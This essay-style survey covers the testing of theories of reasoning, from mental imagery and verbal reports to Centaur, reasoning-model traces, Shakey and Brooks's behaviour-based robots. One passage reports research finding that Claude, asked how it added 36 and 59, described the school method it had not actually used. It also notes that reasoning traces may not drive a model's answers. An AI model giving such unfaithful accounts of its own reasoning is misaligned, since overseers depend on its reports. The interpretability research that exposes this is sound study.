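John Anderson, who later developed ACT-R, gave a more general argument in a 1978 paper, *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists were then debating whether people imagine an object using something like a picture or a list of statements. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawn block figures and asked whether the two had the same shape. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the figures, as if people were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed.

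Anderson argued that a theory of representation makes no predictions until it includes the processes that work on the representation, and that a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation. Suppose one theory holds that people use mental pictures and another that they use descriptions. Let *f* be a translation from pictures to descriptions that loses no distinctions, so that *f*<sup>−1</sup> converts each description back into its picture. If the picture theory has an operation *T* that rotates the picture by one degree, the description theory can have the operation *f T f*<sup>−1</sup>, which converts the description into a picture, rotates it and describes the result. Both theories then give the same answers. Anderson concluded that psychologists could not establish which kind of representation people use without decisive physiological evidence.

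Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who favoured descriptions over pictures, thought Anderson's conclusion too pessimistic. A description theory that follows Anderson's recipe keeps rebuilding the picture, so it still relies on pictures. The extra conversions should also take time. Anderson could assume that they are very fast, but that is an additional claim, which other experiments might contradict.

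Pylyshyn distinguished between weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same output for every input, and strong equivalence, in which they also use the same process. A process test checks for strong equivalence. For example, one program might multiply 12 by 90 by adding up ninety twelves, and another might use long multiplication. They are weakly equivalent, but the first takes about ten times as long for 12 × 90 as for 12 × 9, and the second takes only slightly longer. This difference in timing shows that they are not strongly equivalent. For a model to be strongly equivalent to a person, Pylyshyn also required its basic operations to be ones that the person's fixed mental machinery can perform.

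Response times are evidence about the mind's mechanisms only if those mechanisms, rather than people's beliefs, determine them. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map of an island and then imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Pylyshyn suspected that they knew longer journeys take longer and imagined the journey accordingly. He and Liam Bannon instead asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and the effect of distance disappeared. This shows that instructions and beliefs can make response times increase linearly with distance, but it does not prove that people have no mental pictures.

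### Can people report how they think?

If timings are ambiguous, a researcher might ask people what they did. The analyses of problem-solving protocols relied on what people said. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged this kind of evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), arguing that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

In one experiment, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

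Nisbett and Wilson also used a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to reasoning. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. One of the others, a psychologist, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

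According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in these situations work out a plausible cause from general beliefs about why anyone would act that way. In several of their studies, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. People's explanations may be sincere and even correct, but an outsider could have reached them in the same way.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They held that a person can report the thoughts they are attending to, and that the value of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it:

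- **Saying thoughts that are already in words** should not change the course of thinking.
- **Putting other thoughts into words**, such as an image, may slow a person down but should leave the sequence of thoughts the same.
- **Explaining or justifying thoughts** requires additional thinking, so it may change how the person solves the problem.
- **Reporting after the task** works best when the task was short and the report follows at once. After a delay, or in answer to a general question, people may fill gaps with inference.

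The stocking experiment fails these conditions because the experimenters asked people for causes after they had chosen. The influence of position also appears only in the total of many people's choices, so no single shopper could have observed it. Maier's experiment is more damaging. His subjects also reported afterwards, but thinking aloud might not have revealed the cue's influence, since a cue can influence someone without getting their attention. Ericsson and Simon accepted that this makes verbal reports incomplete.

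The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who says "Seven is taken, so try nine" is reporting a current thought, while someone who says "I tried nine because I always work from the top down" is giving an explanation, which Nisbett and Wilson's evidence gives good reason to distrust. A theory of reasoning needs both the thoughts and the reasons one led to the next, but a protocol can provide only the thoughts with much confidence.

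Even those reports may involve translation. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* that the language of thought is not natural language. If they are right, people who think aloud about logic are translating thoughts that did not start out as words. Ericsson and Simon allow for this, but a researcher would still have to find out what the translation leaves out.

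### Thinking aloud with 640 people

Protocol analysis used to be too slow for large samples, which made it hard to check whether talking changes how people think. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated most of the work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). Another 60 people played without being asked to speak.

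A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph much like Newell's problem behaviour graphs, with the available numbers as states and arithmetic operations as the lines between them. Two of the researchers each coded 50 transcripts by hand, taking an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to finish all 50. At that pace, one person would have needed 816 hours to code the 4,947 usable transcripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven language models they tried, coded them all in under two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than the two coders' graphs agreed with each other.

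People who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of the problems, against 53 per cent for those who played in silence, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer on average. But the same problems were easy or hard in both groups, which supports Ericsson and Simon's view that thinking aloud slows people down without changing how they think. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Ericsson co-wrote that meta-analysis, so independent support is useful.

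Two groups could find the same problems hard and still solve them differently. The researchers also had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because the players had said nothing relevant, so the results describe people who were willing and able to talk.

The graphs contain information that scores do not. Players solved only 20 per cent of the problems that required division. In 47 per cent of the failures, the graphs show no attempt to divide, though players may have considered it without saying so. Players set a subgoal, such as making 12 first, in only 9 per cent of the trials. That is surprisingly low if one expects people to work as GPS did, though they may have had subgoals that they did not mention.

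Players who set one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none, but this pattern was weaker or not significant when two other language models did the coding. Those models made more errors, so Claude's result may be better, but the finding clearly depends on which model does the coding. The coding scheme also assumes that people search through states, so it has no category for a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." Automation makes the coding faster and easier to repeat, but a researcher still has to decide in advance what kinds of thought to look for.

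### Different people, different methods

A theory may describe one person's reasoning correctly and fail for the next person, as Ohlsson found with his block puzzles. The same person may also change methods during an experiment. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* describes an eye-tracking study of such changes, in which people chose the missing part of a pattern. People with higher reasoning ability spent proportionally more time on the pattern and waited longer before looking at the possible answers, which suggests that they worked out what the answer should be instead of eliminating options. They also shifted further in this direction as the test went on.

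Averaging over such differences can produce a result that is true of nobody. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* gives an example from a simulation of people working out what a speaker means. Correct answers came faster on average in the complex trials than in the simple ones, although the reasoning that solves a complex trial takes longer. Some correct answers came from a simulated person who gave up quickly and guessed right, and these fast answers lowered the average time.

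Suppose that reasoning takes 8 seconds on an easy problem and 10 on a hard one, while a guess takes 2 on either. If one in ten correct answers to the easy problem is a guess, the average time for a correct answer is 7.4 seconds. If half the correct answers to the hard problem are guesses, the average is 6. A psychologist with only the averages would conclude that the hard problem takes less thought. The whole distribution of times would help here, because the guesses form a separate cluster.

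### Centaur, a model of human choices

One response to this variety is to train a single model on a very large amount of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, and wrote it all out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

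For each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. The measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64 and 57 per cent for the choice the person made.

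Centaur also did better than the original Llama on a logical reasoning experiment, although it had not been trained on any such experiments. This test is the most relevant to theories of reasoning, but it included no specialised model for comparison. Most of Centaur's training data concerned learning and decision-making.

Critics objected to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging systems by their outputs alone may rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one as equal, which is Pylyshyn's point about weak equivalence. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a path to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no account of mental mechanisms and the same method would probably work on any data with statistical regularities.

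An experiment by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues supports the critics. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur perfectly repeated 256 digits in a test of short-term memory. Centaur therefore lacks the limit of about seven symbols that helped Simon and Newell explain how chess players search.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal states predicted people's brain activity better than the original Llama's did. That seems to be evidence about process, but in its 2026 discussion of such comparisons, *Representation Biases* leaves open whether different systems agree mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, even if other features matter more to their computations.

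Centaur still has a more modest use despite these objections. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used a language model to generate a rule for how people chose: they pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the choices less well than Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two strategies, and it then fitted as well as Centaur. They used Centaur to find out how much of the behaviour was predictable, and the explanation was the simple rule they wrote afterwards. Another rule might fit equally well, so the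 identifiability problem remains.

### Reasoning models and human response times

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The length of a trace in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, is a rough measure of effort. De Varda and colleagues compared this measure with human response times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). According to MIT News's summary, the problems that need the most processing from the models also take people more time to solve.

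*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between a model's average number of tokens and people's average time across seven kinds of task, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points. The within-task correlation is better evidence that token counts follow the difficulty of individual problems.

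Some of that relation could reflect the length of the question. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns inferring the best explanation of some facts, question length alone correlated at 0.669 with human response time. After the researchers controlled for length, the relation remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

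Vankov and colleagues tested whether the trace mattered to the answer by making GPT-OSS-120B produce longer or shorter traces, or none. Its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. It also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, which people take longer to add. They suggested that the models had merely learned from their training data to write more about harder problems.

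Hu and Wang defend the similarity with more detailed comparisons. They varied the kind of arithmetic, how many numbers a problem contained, how long those numbers were, and whether a sum needed carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models used more tokens on the harder version, which also took people longer. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. They also cite earlier work in which models trained to copy another model's traces matched human times much less well than the original model did. That counts against Vankov's explanation, which implies that copying long demonstrations should be enough to produce the match.

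They also report that the correlations stayed the same when they changed the model's effort setting. This is weaker support because the setting hardly changed the length of the traces on arithmetic and, as they acknowledge, a stable result means little if the manipulation failed. Their statistical tests were inconclusive.

None of these comparisons establishes that models and people reason by the same steps. In a reply to critics, de Varda and colleagues said the similarity lies in what a problem demands of any efficient solver. This more limited claim is plausible. Similarly, a bird and a car both take longer over a longer journey, mostly because of the distance rather than how they move.

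Language models and people can also make similar mistakes. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that a logic problem's content affects how both answer it, even where only its form should matter. Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared correct answers, because solving the task does not require them. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the mistakes without the process that causes them in people.

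### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also test a language model in a way they can't test a person, by examining and changing its internal states. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, traced how these units affected each other, and checked the results by suppressing some of the units in the original model.

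When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The explanation is plausible and leads to the right answer, but it does not describe the process that Lindsey and colleagues found. Claude learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of example, and its training did not require a connection between the two. Because Claude gave its explanation afterwards, it resembles the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment more than someone thinking aloud. As a sufficiency test, the case shows that a system can give a fluent, conventional account of a process it did not use, but it does not show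 how often people do so.

A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud, but the written steps may not cause the model's answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research in which deleting half of the reasoning steps barely affected a model's performance. A person's spoken words need not cause their answer either, since Ericsson and Simon treated such words as a sign of the underlying thoughts. With a model, researchers can look for the computation behind the words, but Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

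### The same obstacles with animals

Animals give no verbal reports, so researchers avoid the problem of invented reports but lose the only record that can reveal many steps of a single attempt. Individual animals differ and change with experience, as people do. Their internal processes are hidden too, although experimenters can record from or cut an animal's nerve cells in ways they could rarely justify with a person.

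Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour in animals. Townsend mentions a dispute in human and animal psychology over whether a creature that responds correctly to a small number of objects has counted them one by one or taken in the quantity at once. This is another version of the choice between serial and parallel processing.

Gershenson gives the example of fiddler crabs, which run away from anything taller than themselves. Someone who had seen them flee only from birds might credit them with a concept of "predator". An experimenter can test that idea by showing the crabs a tall, harmless object. If they run from it too, that is evidence against the idea, but it doesn't settle whether they have a concept of "something taller than me", as Gershenson believes, or only a reflex triggered by tall shapes. Experimenters can find out what makes a crab run by changing what it sees.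 Whether the crab has a concept is a question about a representation inside it, which is as hard to answer for a crab as for a person.

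## Why did behaviour-based AI break away in the 1980s?

The founders of behaviour-based AI complained more about how badly reasoning worked in a robot than about how hard it was to test theories of reasoning. A standard example was Shakey, a robot that a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built and rebuilt between 1966 and 1972.

### Shakey blocks a door

Shakey was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range finder and wire whiskers that detected collisions. A radio link connected it to a computer too big for it to carry. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints the team's plan for a demonstration that they later carried out and filmed. Shakey starts in one room of a seven-room test area and has to block a door two rooms away with a box. The task goes as follows:

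1. An experimenter types the instruction in English, and a program translates it into a logical formula that will be true once the box is in front of the door.
2. A planner called STRIPS consults the model, which consists of 170 logical statements about the rooms, doors, boxes and robot. It uses means-ends analysis, as GPS did, to choose actions, and a theorem prover to check that each action is possible.
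3. STRIPS produces a plan with five steps: go to the door of the next room, go through it, go to the door of the room with the box, go through that, and push the box into place.
4. Another program, PLANEX, starts the first action. After each action it checks the model to see what still needs doing.
5. In the middle room, the experimenters have put an extra box in front of the second door. A vision program detects it, works out its position and adds it to the model.
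6. PLANEX looks for another way to carry out the same general plan and finds a route through a third room. Shakey takes this route and pushes the original box to the door.

The vision program in step 5 relied heavily on the model. It pointed the camera at where the obstacle seemed to be and took a coarse picture. It used the model to calculate where the wall met the floor, then erased everything above that line to remove skirting boards and door frames. It divided the rest of the picture into patches of similar brightness, decided which patch was the floor, and treated the likeliest neighbouring patches as the sides of a box. The lower corners of those sides gave the box's position. This worked only if the robot's position in the model was accurate to within about a foot.

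Shakey tracked its position by counting the steps of its motors, so errors built up as it rolled. The software kept an estimate of the error. When the estimate grew too large, the software used the camera to photograph a landmark, such as a door frame, and corrected the position.

All this took a long time. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day Shakey could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours. The cart moved slowly, and the software had to wait for some actions to finish before starting others. When planning a path across a room, the software chose the one with the fewest straight sections over the shortest, because this saved both computing and driving. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Shakey* that the robot probably never covered a kilometre in its working life. By November 2014, three of its successors at Carnegie Mellon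 University had together covered 1,000 km.

The demonstration used the second version of Shakey. The first, completed in 1969, was much less reliable. According to Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, it carried out every action in a plan without checking whether any had worked, so even a correct long plan had almost no chance of success. For example, if each step works 95 per cent of the time, twenty unchecked steps will all work only 36 per cent of the time. The first version also had two models, a grid map for finding routes and a set of logical statements for planning. The computer's memory was too small to update both at once, and the team soon found it impossible to keep track of when the models were inconsistent.

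The second version of Shakey had a single main model and several ways to recover from errors. If the robot bumped into an unknown object, a routine could back the robot away, add the object to the model and plan a path around it without involving PLANEX. Raphael compared such routines to an animal's built-in abilities, like walking and eating. The knowledge-based robot in Maes's sketch follows its list of actions until the next check, so it resembles the first Shakey more than the second.

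But even the second Shakey worked only in rooms that the team had prepared for it. The boxes and wedges were plain red, grey or white, the floor had no visible markings, and evenly spaced ceiling lights almost eliminated shadows. Nothing moved except the robot and whatever it or an experimenter pushed. Raphael wrote in 1972 that the team would very soon start to study surroundings that changed without the robot's knowledge. The project ended that year, so the team never found out how well Shakey would work in them.

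Kuipers and colleagues, who include two of Shakey's builders, blame a change in funding, as the US defence research agency had shifted its support from robotics towards knowledge-based systems and speech understanding. The builders accept that Shakey fell short of their hopes, but point out that its methods lasted. Most modern planning programs describe actions as STRIPS did or in a way derived from it, and the Mars rover Curiosity navigates with a method derived from A*, a route-finding method from the Shakey project.

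### Maes's list of failures

By 1993, Maes had listed the problems researchers met when trying to build autonomous systems with knowledge-based methods, citing Shakey and a later robot, Ambler, as examples. The last column of this table compares her main practical points with the reports on Shakey.

| Problem | Maes's explanation | What happened with Shakey |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Modules work one after another, and modelling and planning need a lot of computing | A task could take hours |
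| Inflexible | A change passes through many stages before it affects what the robot does, and designers assume few surprises | The second version could get round an unexpected box, but in rooms where little else changed |
| Brittle | Small differences from the expected situation cause failure, and one confused module can stop the whole system | The vision program needed plain objects, even lighting and a nearly correct position |
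| Hard to link symbols to sensor data | Readings are ambiguous or wrong, and it is difficult to keep track of which object is which | In a room whose contents were supposedly known, the software assumed that any box it saw was the nearest one in its model |
| Hard to build the model by hand | The model has to be complete and consistent for its predictions to be reliable | Seven rooms and three boxes took 170 statements |

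The fourth problem could easily have caused mistakes. If a visitor had carried a new box into a known room, the software would have recorded that an old box had moved, and the plan would have been wrong even if every step of the reasoning was valid.

Maes also mentions that the time general planning takes can grow explosively with the size of the problem. Shakey's builders tried to limit this growth by storing each plan in a general form, so that STRIPS could reuse parts of it.

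Not all of these problems count against reasoning with symbols, since the slowness was partly due to the computers of the time. According to Feigenbaum, the largest machine the team could have bought from the manufacturer DEC in 1966 did 250,000 additions per second, while a desktop computer in 2015 could do about 16,000 times as many operations. A faster computer would have shortened the planning but would not have helped the software recognise the visitor's box as a new one.

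### The frame problem and the symbol grounding problem

Maes's list also includes theoretical problems. The best known is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In its original form, it is the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged.

Raphael gives the example of a robot at place A that has to shut an open window at place B. The program has a rule that if the robot is at an open window and performs the "shut" action, the window will be closed. The obvious plan is to go to B and shut the window. But the program records only that the window was open before the robot moved, and the rule requires it to be open afterwards. The programmer therefore has to add another rule, that an open window stays open when the robot moves.

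The same difficulty arises for every property that an action does not affect. With ten kinds of action and twenty kinds of property, a programmer might need nearly 200 such rules. The first Shakey used this kind of logic, but Raphael reports that the team eventually abandoned it because of the frame problem.

STRIPS avoided most of the extra rules by treating everything as unchanged unless the programmer specified otherwise. Each action came with a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add. When Shakey crossed a room, for example, STRIPS deleted its old position, added the new one, and left the statements about the window unchanged. The team also linked each more complicated statement to the basic facts it depended on, so that the software would discard it if those facts changed. Nils Nilsson, who helped to design STRIPS, calls this a practical solution to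 the frame problem. It worked for Shakey's rooms, but it depends on the programmer having thought of every effect. If Shakey had pushed a box with a cup on it, the cup would have moved too, and the model would have been wrong unless a programmer had allowed for that.

The symbol grounding problem is about how symbols get their meaning. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named it in 1990, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead them only to more Chinese characters, so they would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad thought that a program with only symbols and rules was in the same position. Such a program links "box" only to other symbols, even though its programmer knows what the word means.

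Shakey's camera partly connected its symbols to real objects, because the software could use a picture to add a box to its model or change the box's position. However, the programmers had decided in advance which patterns of light and dark would count as a box. Outside the rooms where Shakey operated, the software would often have failed to match the symbol to real boxes.

Verschure and Althaus trace both problems to the designer specifying the system's model of the world in advance, which Paul Verschure had called "the problem of a prioris". The symbols then reflect the designer's way of dividing up the world, which may not suit the robot's surroundings. The designer also makes each symbol stand for one separate thing, so the program has to search through all of them to find out what a change affects. Verschure and Althaus propose that the system instead acquire its knowledge through its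 own sensors and actions.

Verschure and Althaus's diagnosis explains the symbol grounding problem well but the frame problem only in part. A robot that had learned a thousand separate facts for itself would still need a way to decide which were still true after it moved a box. They blame both the use of separate symbols and the fact that the designer chose them, but learning would fix only the second problem.

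They tested their own remedy in a series of robots. One began with a few reflexes, such as turning away after a collision, and learned to associate readings from its longer-range sensors with the events that triggered those reflexes. It could then avoid obstacles before hitting them, and it also began to follow walls, which nobody had programmed it to do. However, the designers still chose the reflexes, and these determined which events the robot could learn about. Verschure and Althaus accept that behaviour-based AI does not escape the problem simply by doing without representations, and argue that its leading examples also depended on their designers' assumptions about the world.

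### Brooks's case for starting with simple creatures

In 1986, Rodney Brooks published his subsumption architecture, in which layers of simple behaviours run together and higher layers can override lower ones. Over the next five years, he argued in several essays that AI should start with complete creatures built this way.

One of Brooks's arguments came from evolution. His essay "Intelligence without Representation" dated the first single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first insects to 450 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. It put writing at less than 5,000 years old and expert knowledge at only a few hundred. By these dates, evolution took about three billion years to produce an insect, but less than half a billion more to produce people who could reason. Brooks concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple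 once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

The dates support him only if the time evolution took is a good measure of difficulty, and it may not be. Evolution does not work towards reasoning as an engineer would, and for most of that time it was producing cells, which a roboticist can do without. The argument is stronger as a warning against judging a task's difficulty by how hard it seems to people. AI researchers had treated theorem proving as hard and crossing a room as easy on that basis. Shakey's builders found out how misleading this was when they planned to use existing vision methods and there were so few that they had to develop their own.

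Brooks also argued that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can sense a chair when it gets there does not need a stored record of the chair's position, and so cannot be misled by an outdated one. Maes adds several ways a robot can use its surroundings. It can rely on regular features of offices, such as flat floors and standard-sized doors. It can use the state of a room as a reminder of which jobs remain. It can also avoid obstacles in a building by following closely behind a person.

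Brooks's argument is convincing for whatever the robot can sense at the moment, such as the chair in its path. But when Shakey's task began, the box was two rooms away, out of the camera's view. A robot with no record of the box would have had to search for it, unless a designer had provided some other way to lead it there.

A third argument concerned how to divide up the work. AI researchers had mostly studied vision, planning, language and learning separately, hoping that somebody would eventually put the pieces together. Anna Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a retrospective that shares its title with Brooks's essay, quotes his objection that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed into the right subpieces". He proposed building a simple but complete creature, testing it in the real world and then adding to it.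 Shakey's history gives him some support. Raphael reports that the team had to assemble the whole robot before they discovered two research problems that specialists had overlooked: how to represent the data, and how to monitor a plan while the robot carried it out. But the Shakey team drew a different lesson from building a complete robot, which was to improve the model and the monitoring.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) also argued that AI had gone wrong because the standard design of computers had influenced researchers' models of thought, although biological intelligence works quite differently. He based his own approach on the principles of situatedness (the direct connection to the surroundings that Maes also described) and embodiment (having a physical body through which to sense and act). Shakey had a body too, so it differed from Brooks's robots mainly in that its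 planner worked on a description of its surroundings.

### Two replies to Brooks

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but not that the agents had to be robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed using operating systems and databases as environments. His group was developing a "softbot", or software robot, for the Unix operating system. It used Unix commands as its sensors and motors, listing the files in a directory with one command and moving them with another. Other users could change the files while the softbot was working, so it had to plan with incomplete information and check its results along the way.

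Etzioni pointed out that software is much cheaper to build and experiment on than a robot. He also thought that robots drew researchers into the mechanics of seeing and moving and away from AI's central problems. Brooks would have answered that seeing and moving were the central problems. A softbot receives a file's name as symbols, so it never has to work out from a blurred picture whether it is looking at a file. Software environments can test how an agent deals with change and missing information, but they largely avoid the symbol grounding problem. Maes's interface agents also had no physical bodies, which suggests that she accepted at least Etzioni's point about cost.

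In a 1993 article in *Cognitive Science*, Herbert Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera defended symbols. They were replying to researchers, including Brooks, who emphasised situated action, which depends more on the details of the moment than on a plan. Vera and Simon argued that the systems these researchers had built were thoroughly symbolic. If a robot's sensors produce an internal signal that stands for an obstacle and makes the robot turn, then on their view that signal is a symbol. They added that some conventional symbolic systems already performed well in tasks that demanded quick responses, and they doubted that situated systems could be extended to complex tasks. David Kirsh raised a related objection about tasks that seem to require concepts.

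Vera and Simon were right that Brooks's robots had internal states that carried information about the world, and Maes said the same of behaviour-based systems in general. But Vera and Simon defined a symbol so broadly that a single bit recording whether something is in the way counts as one. In 1975, Newell and Simon had required a physical symbol system to create, modify and interpret structures made of symbols, and a one-bit signal does none of this. Under the broader definition, Shakey and Brooks's robots both use symbols, but only Shakey searches through a model before it moves. Brooks cared most about this difference, and Vera and Simon's definition does not settle which method is better for a robot.

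### A separate field

Shakey's problems were well known by 1972, but Maes dates the new wave to 1985, so those problems cannot fully explain the timing. One change in between was better hardware. Nilsson wrote in 1984 that smaller and cheaper computers had made autonomous robots much more realistic than fifteen years earlier, and that several new robot projects were under way.

The end of the expert-systems boom probably also made researchers more willing to listen to Brooks. According to Steels's history of the field, expert systems such as MYCIN brought in venture capital, new companies and huge conferences in the early 1980s, but they also shifted attention from understanding intelligence to finding useful applications, and fundamental research slowed down. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many companies developed expert systems, collapsed as cheaper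 general-purpose computers caught up. Maes wrote that the public had come to regard AI as a failure just as many insiders felt that something exciting was happening. The downturn did not show that Brooks was right about robots, since expert systems like MYCIN did not have to move around in the physical world.

Some of the new field's ideas came from people who built no robots. In 1985, Stewart Wilson introduced the "animat", a simulated animal that lived on a grid among trees and food. It could sense only the squares next to it, and it had to learn which way to move. It started with random rules, strengthened those that led to food and bred new rules from the successful ones. Wilson later proposed this approach as a general research method. Researchers would start with a whole but very simple animal in a simple environment, then make the environment harder and find out what the animal needed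 to cope.

In September 1987, Christopher Langton organised a workshop at Los Alamos, New Mexico, on artificial life, the study of life through artificial systems that behave like living ones. Three years later, in Paris, Jean-Arcady Meyer and Wilson held the first conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour, "From Animals to Animats". The journal *Adaptive Behavior* followed in 1992, and *Artificial Life* soon afterwards. Its first volume included Steels's account of behaviour-oriented AI.

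These institutions brought AI researchers together with biologists who studied animal behaviour, evolution and development. They also gave researchers a place to publish work that other AI specialists might not accept. Maes reports that some colleagues thought the new approach was no different from what they had always done, while others doubted that it was scientific.

But the two communities never separated completely. Brooks wrote *Intelligence Without Reason* for a prize lecture at the main international AI conference. Maes's 1993 paper appeared in the proceedings of the second adaptive behaviour conference and, later that year, in those of the Cognitive Science Society. Etzioni, Vera and Simon thought the new work important enough to answer in print.

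The results gave roboticists a good reason to change their methods, but much less reason to start a separate field. Running Shakey from a central model had taken a lot of computing and preparation, and even its builders had moved some decisions into routines that responded directly to events. But the second Shakey had already combined planning with quick local corrections, so an obvious next step would have been to strengthen the corrections and keep the planner, as Arkin and MacKenzie later did. Nobody had shown that an animat or an insect-like robot could do what STRIPS did.

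The choice of problems probably did more to keep the groups apart. A researcher who wanted to know how an insect survives had little use for a better theorem prover, and could learn more from a biologist than from a logician. Over time, some researchers made this difference part of their definition of AI. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2007), Pfeifer and Bongard divide the field into one branch that develops useful algorithms or robots and another that tries to understand intelligence. They say the second must take an embodied approach. This division leaves out Newell and Simon, whose programs had no bodies but were meant to explain human thinking.

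## How does a behaviour-based system act without a central plan?

Brooks's robots had many small controllers, and fixed wiring determined which could interrupt which. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes an early version of this design. It controlled a robot about 17 inches across that had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measured distance by timing echoes.

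Brooks had not yet given up on planning. His paper lists eight levels of competence, from lowest to highest: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building maps, noticing changes, reasoning about particular objects, making plans that change the world, and reasoning about how objects behave. By 1986 he had built the first two levels and part of the third. Gat (1998) notes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the paper ostensibly presents the design as compatible with the usual cycle of sensing, planning and acting, but that the modules in its examples work quite differently.

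### State machines and wires

Each module in the subsumption architecture is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and switches between them when simple conditions are met. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states. A module can also store some data and call short programs to do arithmetic. Modules share no memory. They receive messages on input wires and send them on output wires. Each input holds only the latest message, and modules send no acknowledgements, so messages often get lost.

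The module called Avoid, for example, works like this:

1. It waits until it has a heading, which is the direction the robot should take, and a force, which represents the combined effect of nearby obstacles.
2. It combines the two into a single direction of travel.
3. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, it ignores it and goes back to waiting.
4. Otherwise, it sends a command to the module that turns the robot, then goes back to waiting.

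Other modules use timers. Wander, for instance, produces a new heading about every ten seconds.

One module can interfere with another in two ways. In suppression, a wire from the first module ends at the second's input. A message on this wire replaces the usual input, which is then blocked for a fixed time. In inhibition, the wire ends at the second module's output, and a message on it only blocks that output for a fixed time. Because the blocking expires, a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again without any module having to detect a fault.

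Brooks built the lowest layer first, debugged it and then left it unchanged. Each new layer could read and interfere with signals from the layers below, but those layers kept running.

| Layer | Main modules | What the robot does with this layer and those below it |
|---|---|---|
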